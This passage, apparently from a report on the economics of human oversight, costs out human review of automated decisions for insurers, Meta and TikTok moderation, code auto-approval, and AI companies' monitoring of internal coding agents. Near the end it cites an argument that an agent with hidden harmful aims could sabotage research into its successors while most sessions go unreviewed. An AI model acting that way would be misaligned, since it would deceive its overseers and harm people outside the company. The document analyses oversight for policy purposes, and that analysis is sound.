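If a law requires every insurer to check every claim, no insurer loses business to a rival that skips the checks. Each insurer's costs rise by up to $2.00 per claim, and if competition had already kept profits low, prices rise by about the same amount. Where firms pay only $100 of each $300 loss, the law requires them to spend $2.00 to prevent $3.00 in total losses, which they would not do on their own. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the same law requires them to spend $2.00 to prevent $1.50. Buyers may also want fewer decisions at the higher price.

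Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules as useful mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule reduces firms' profits, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that require oversight may fall behind those that do not. The formula for the review bill, N × r × t × w, shows the first problem. A law that requires a person to look at every decision sets r to 1 but does not set t, the time per review, so a firm that does not benefit from the reviews can comply by making them very short.

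The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as including the ability to spot anomalies, stay alert to the temptation to trust the machine too much, interpret its output, and override or reverse it. These requirements concern d more than r, because a reviewer who approves everything does not meet them, but they don't set a time per decision. Mitchell and colleagues add that frameworks for overseeing AI contain little about whether people can realistically meet such requirements for each decision.

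*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a mixture of American state laws. Washington passed a law in 2026 that will require a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny someone a healthcare benefit. A Texas law passed in 2025 goes further and bans the use of algorithms to deny such benefits. A Virginia law requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Under some bills, a business doesn't have to disclose that it used AI if there has been any human review of, for example, a healthcare document. Khan warns that even a cursory review can then let a business avoid disclosure.

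Health insurers can cut review time even where the law already requires review. Suppose an insurer pays a physician $150 an hour to review denials. A 10-minute review costs $25.00 and a 10-second review costs 42 cents. If the law requires only that a physician review each denial, the insurer might count either as compliance, and a patient who wrongly goes without treatment suffers much of the harm from a missed error. The insurer therefore has a reason to choose 10 seconds, however many denials it handles. If the AI system costs 2 cents per denial, review would still make up 95 per cent of the total cost, even though very little checking would take place.

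The Washington law applies only to denials, so it also reduces what the insurer gains by denying a claim. If the physician really spends 10 minutes on the review, denying a $20 claim costs more than paying it, and the insurer would save money by approving small claims even when the AI system recommends denying them.

Some bills address the quality of review more directly. A California bill would require an employer's reviewer to gather independent evidence about a worker before acting on an algorithm's recommendation. An earlier version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that might pressure workers to accept the software's recommendations. Such rules make a 10-second check harder to defend, though an inspector would have to examine how reviewers work, not only whether someone signed.

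### Product reviews and moderation at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviews new products for privacy and safety risks before it releases them. According to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*, the broadcaster NPR saw internal documents in which Meta aimed to have AI do up to 90 per cent of these assessments. Product teams fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements. Meta told NPR that it would leave only low-risk decisions to AI and keep human experts for new and complex issues.

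Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, gave the company's reasons for using AI in risk review in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts often spent hours collecting information and filling in forms before a review could start. He wanted a solution "fit for our scale", and listed speed and consistency among the benefits. In most cases, he wrote, AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy.

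These reasons concern volume and waiting, but Protti did not claim that the number of reviews had grown. The cost of reviewers' time is an unlikely motive if each review takes a few hours. At 10 hours each and $100 an hour, 50,000 reviews would cost $50 million a year, which is little for a company of Meta's size, and a delayed product launch could cost more. A former Meta executive told NPR that less scrutiny makes the company less likely to prevent its products from harming others. If so, Meta avoids the wait, and its users bear part of the resulting harm.

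Money plays a larger part in the dispute over moderation. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 per cent for some kinds of content and expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason, and says its models make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more real violations.

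Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these figures come from internal tests that nobody outside Meta has verified, and that it is unclear what counted as a mistake or which languages Meta tested. In March 2026 Meta promised to rely mainly on AI only once it consistently did better than existing methods. The tests date from since that month, after the models had already taken over half of the requests. Meta may have run earlier tests without publishing them, but the public evidence on error rates came after the cuts.

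Even if the 13 per cent figure is right, it supports replacing human moderators with AI as the first judge, not leaving AI unchecked. Suppose people misjudge 10 per cent of difficult posts and the AI system misjudges 8.7 per cent. A person who checked the AI system's decisions and caught a quarter of its mistakes would cut the error rate to about 6.5 per cent. Whether Meta finds that worth paying for depends on what a mistake costs the company, but much of the harm falls on the person whose post or account disappears.

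Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that Meta had cut some moderation teams by half. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claims that the AI systems misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, counted 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. One group's count doesn't show that AI caused the increase or that every removal was a mistake. Repro Uncensored found a documented response in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal.

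Meta could also save money without cutting review, by hiring moderators in countries where wages are lower than in the United States. The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026) describes the tens of thousands of contract moderators Meta has used in countries such as India and the Philippines. Since Meta had already moved much of the work abroad, replacing people with AI was the larger remaining saving.

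### Moderators at TikTok

TikTok has cut moderators for two years in a row. It dismissed about 400 in London before Christmas 2025, according to Antena 3's *Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet*. The company attributed the cuts to a global restructuring and said that automated systems already removed 91 per cent of violating content. But it began the dismissal process a week before the moderators were due to vote on forming a union. Former employees are suing TikTok for union-busting, which it denies. If they are right, the cut had more to do with wages and the workers' bargaining power than with the cost of machines.

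In July 2026 TikTok announced another round of job cuts. Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* quotes a spokesperson on "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs" and notes that the company did not attribute the cuts to AI moderation. In Ireland, TikTok planned a net cut of about 300 workers after creating 320 new posts, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) reports that the platforms are turning to AI and also moving part of the work elsewhere. People still review content in the jobs that move, so the number of dismissals overstates the fall in r × t.

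Former moderators say in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026) that automated systems mistake a finger gun for a firearm and stains on a wall for blood. TikTok's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much such errors would have to cost for human checks to be worthwhile. In the second quarter of 2026, it restored about one video after an appeal for every 30 it removed. The error rate is probably higher because not everyone appeals, though some of the restored videos may date from earlier removals. A 30-second check at $40 an hour costs 33 cents. At an error rate of one in 30, checks that caught half of the wrong removals would pay for themselves only if each wrong removal cost TikTok about $20. Users may be annoyed when a video disappears for a few days, but TikTok probably loses much less than $20.

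The number of videos was growing before both rounds of cuts, but growth alone would have led TikTok to keep its moderators and review a smaller share of videos. TikTok also dismissed moderators, so it must have decided that their work was worth less than their pay, or that it could get the work done more cheaply.

### Code that nobody approves

Meta is the clearest case of review declining as the volume of work grew, before the firm formally automated it with its RADAR system. Nagappan (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, reports that each developer submitted 51 per cent more changes than a year earlier and that the changes people accepted into the code base contained 106 per cent more lines. If both figures applied to the same work, each developer was producing about three times as many lines. AI agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of the growth. Over the same period,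 the share of changes that received a timely review fell.

Meta's RADAR system scores each code change for risk and approves those that pass a series of automated checks, including a review by a language model. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. Meta first set the risk limit for approval at the 25th percentile and later raised it to the 50th. Developers undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

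We would expect these low rates from a system that picks the safest changes, so they don't show what human reviewers would have caught in the same changes. They fit the view that firms decide which checks to drop first based on error rates. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the open-source project PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the software company Sonar describe similar arrangements in which people still review risky changes.

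People inside AI companies review an even smaller share of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' disclosures that OpenAI passes 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' sessions to people for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 session records a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand records, so people read at most about one in a million.

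Anthropic's figures imply at least 50 million records a week, and spending one minute on each would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers. No change in reviewers' pay would make full review possible at that volume. A random sample of 50 records would almost certainly miss a rare problem, so the value of the human check depends on how well the monitors choose what to flag. Pistillo and colleagues attribute cuts in human review to competition between companies and the delay that reviewers cause. They also argue that an agent with hidden harmful aims could sabotage research into its successors, in which case much of the loss would fall on people outside the company.

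Individual users of coding agents are an unusual case because they often bear the consequences of their own mistakes. An agent may ask its user for permission before each action. Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that results, in which users keep approving requests but stop attending to them. They also cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

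Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, one in a thousand would do damage, and the user's time is worth $100 an hour. A careful 10-second review costs 28 cents. If these reviews catch half of the harmful requests, they pay for themselves only if the average harmful request would cause more than about $550 in damage. Letting the agent run without asking may therefore be reasonable, even for a user who will have to repair any damage. The decision depends mainly on the large number of requests and their low error rate, and the price of the agent's work doesn't affect it.

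An agent could ask the user less often. If all the harmful requests were among the one in a hundred that delete files or send data elsewhere, the agent could ask only about those. The user would then see one request a day, and one in ten of these requests would be harmful. Careful review would be worth its cost if a harmful request would do more than about $6 of damage.
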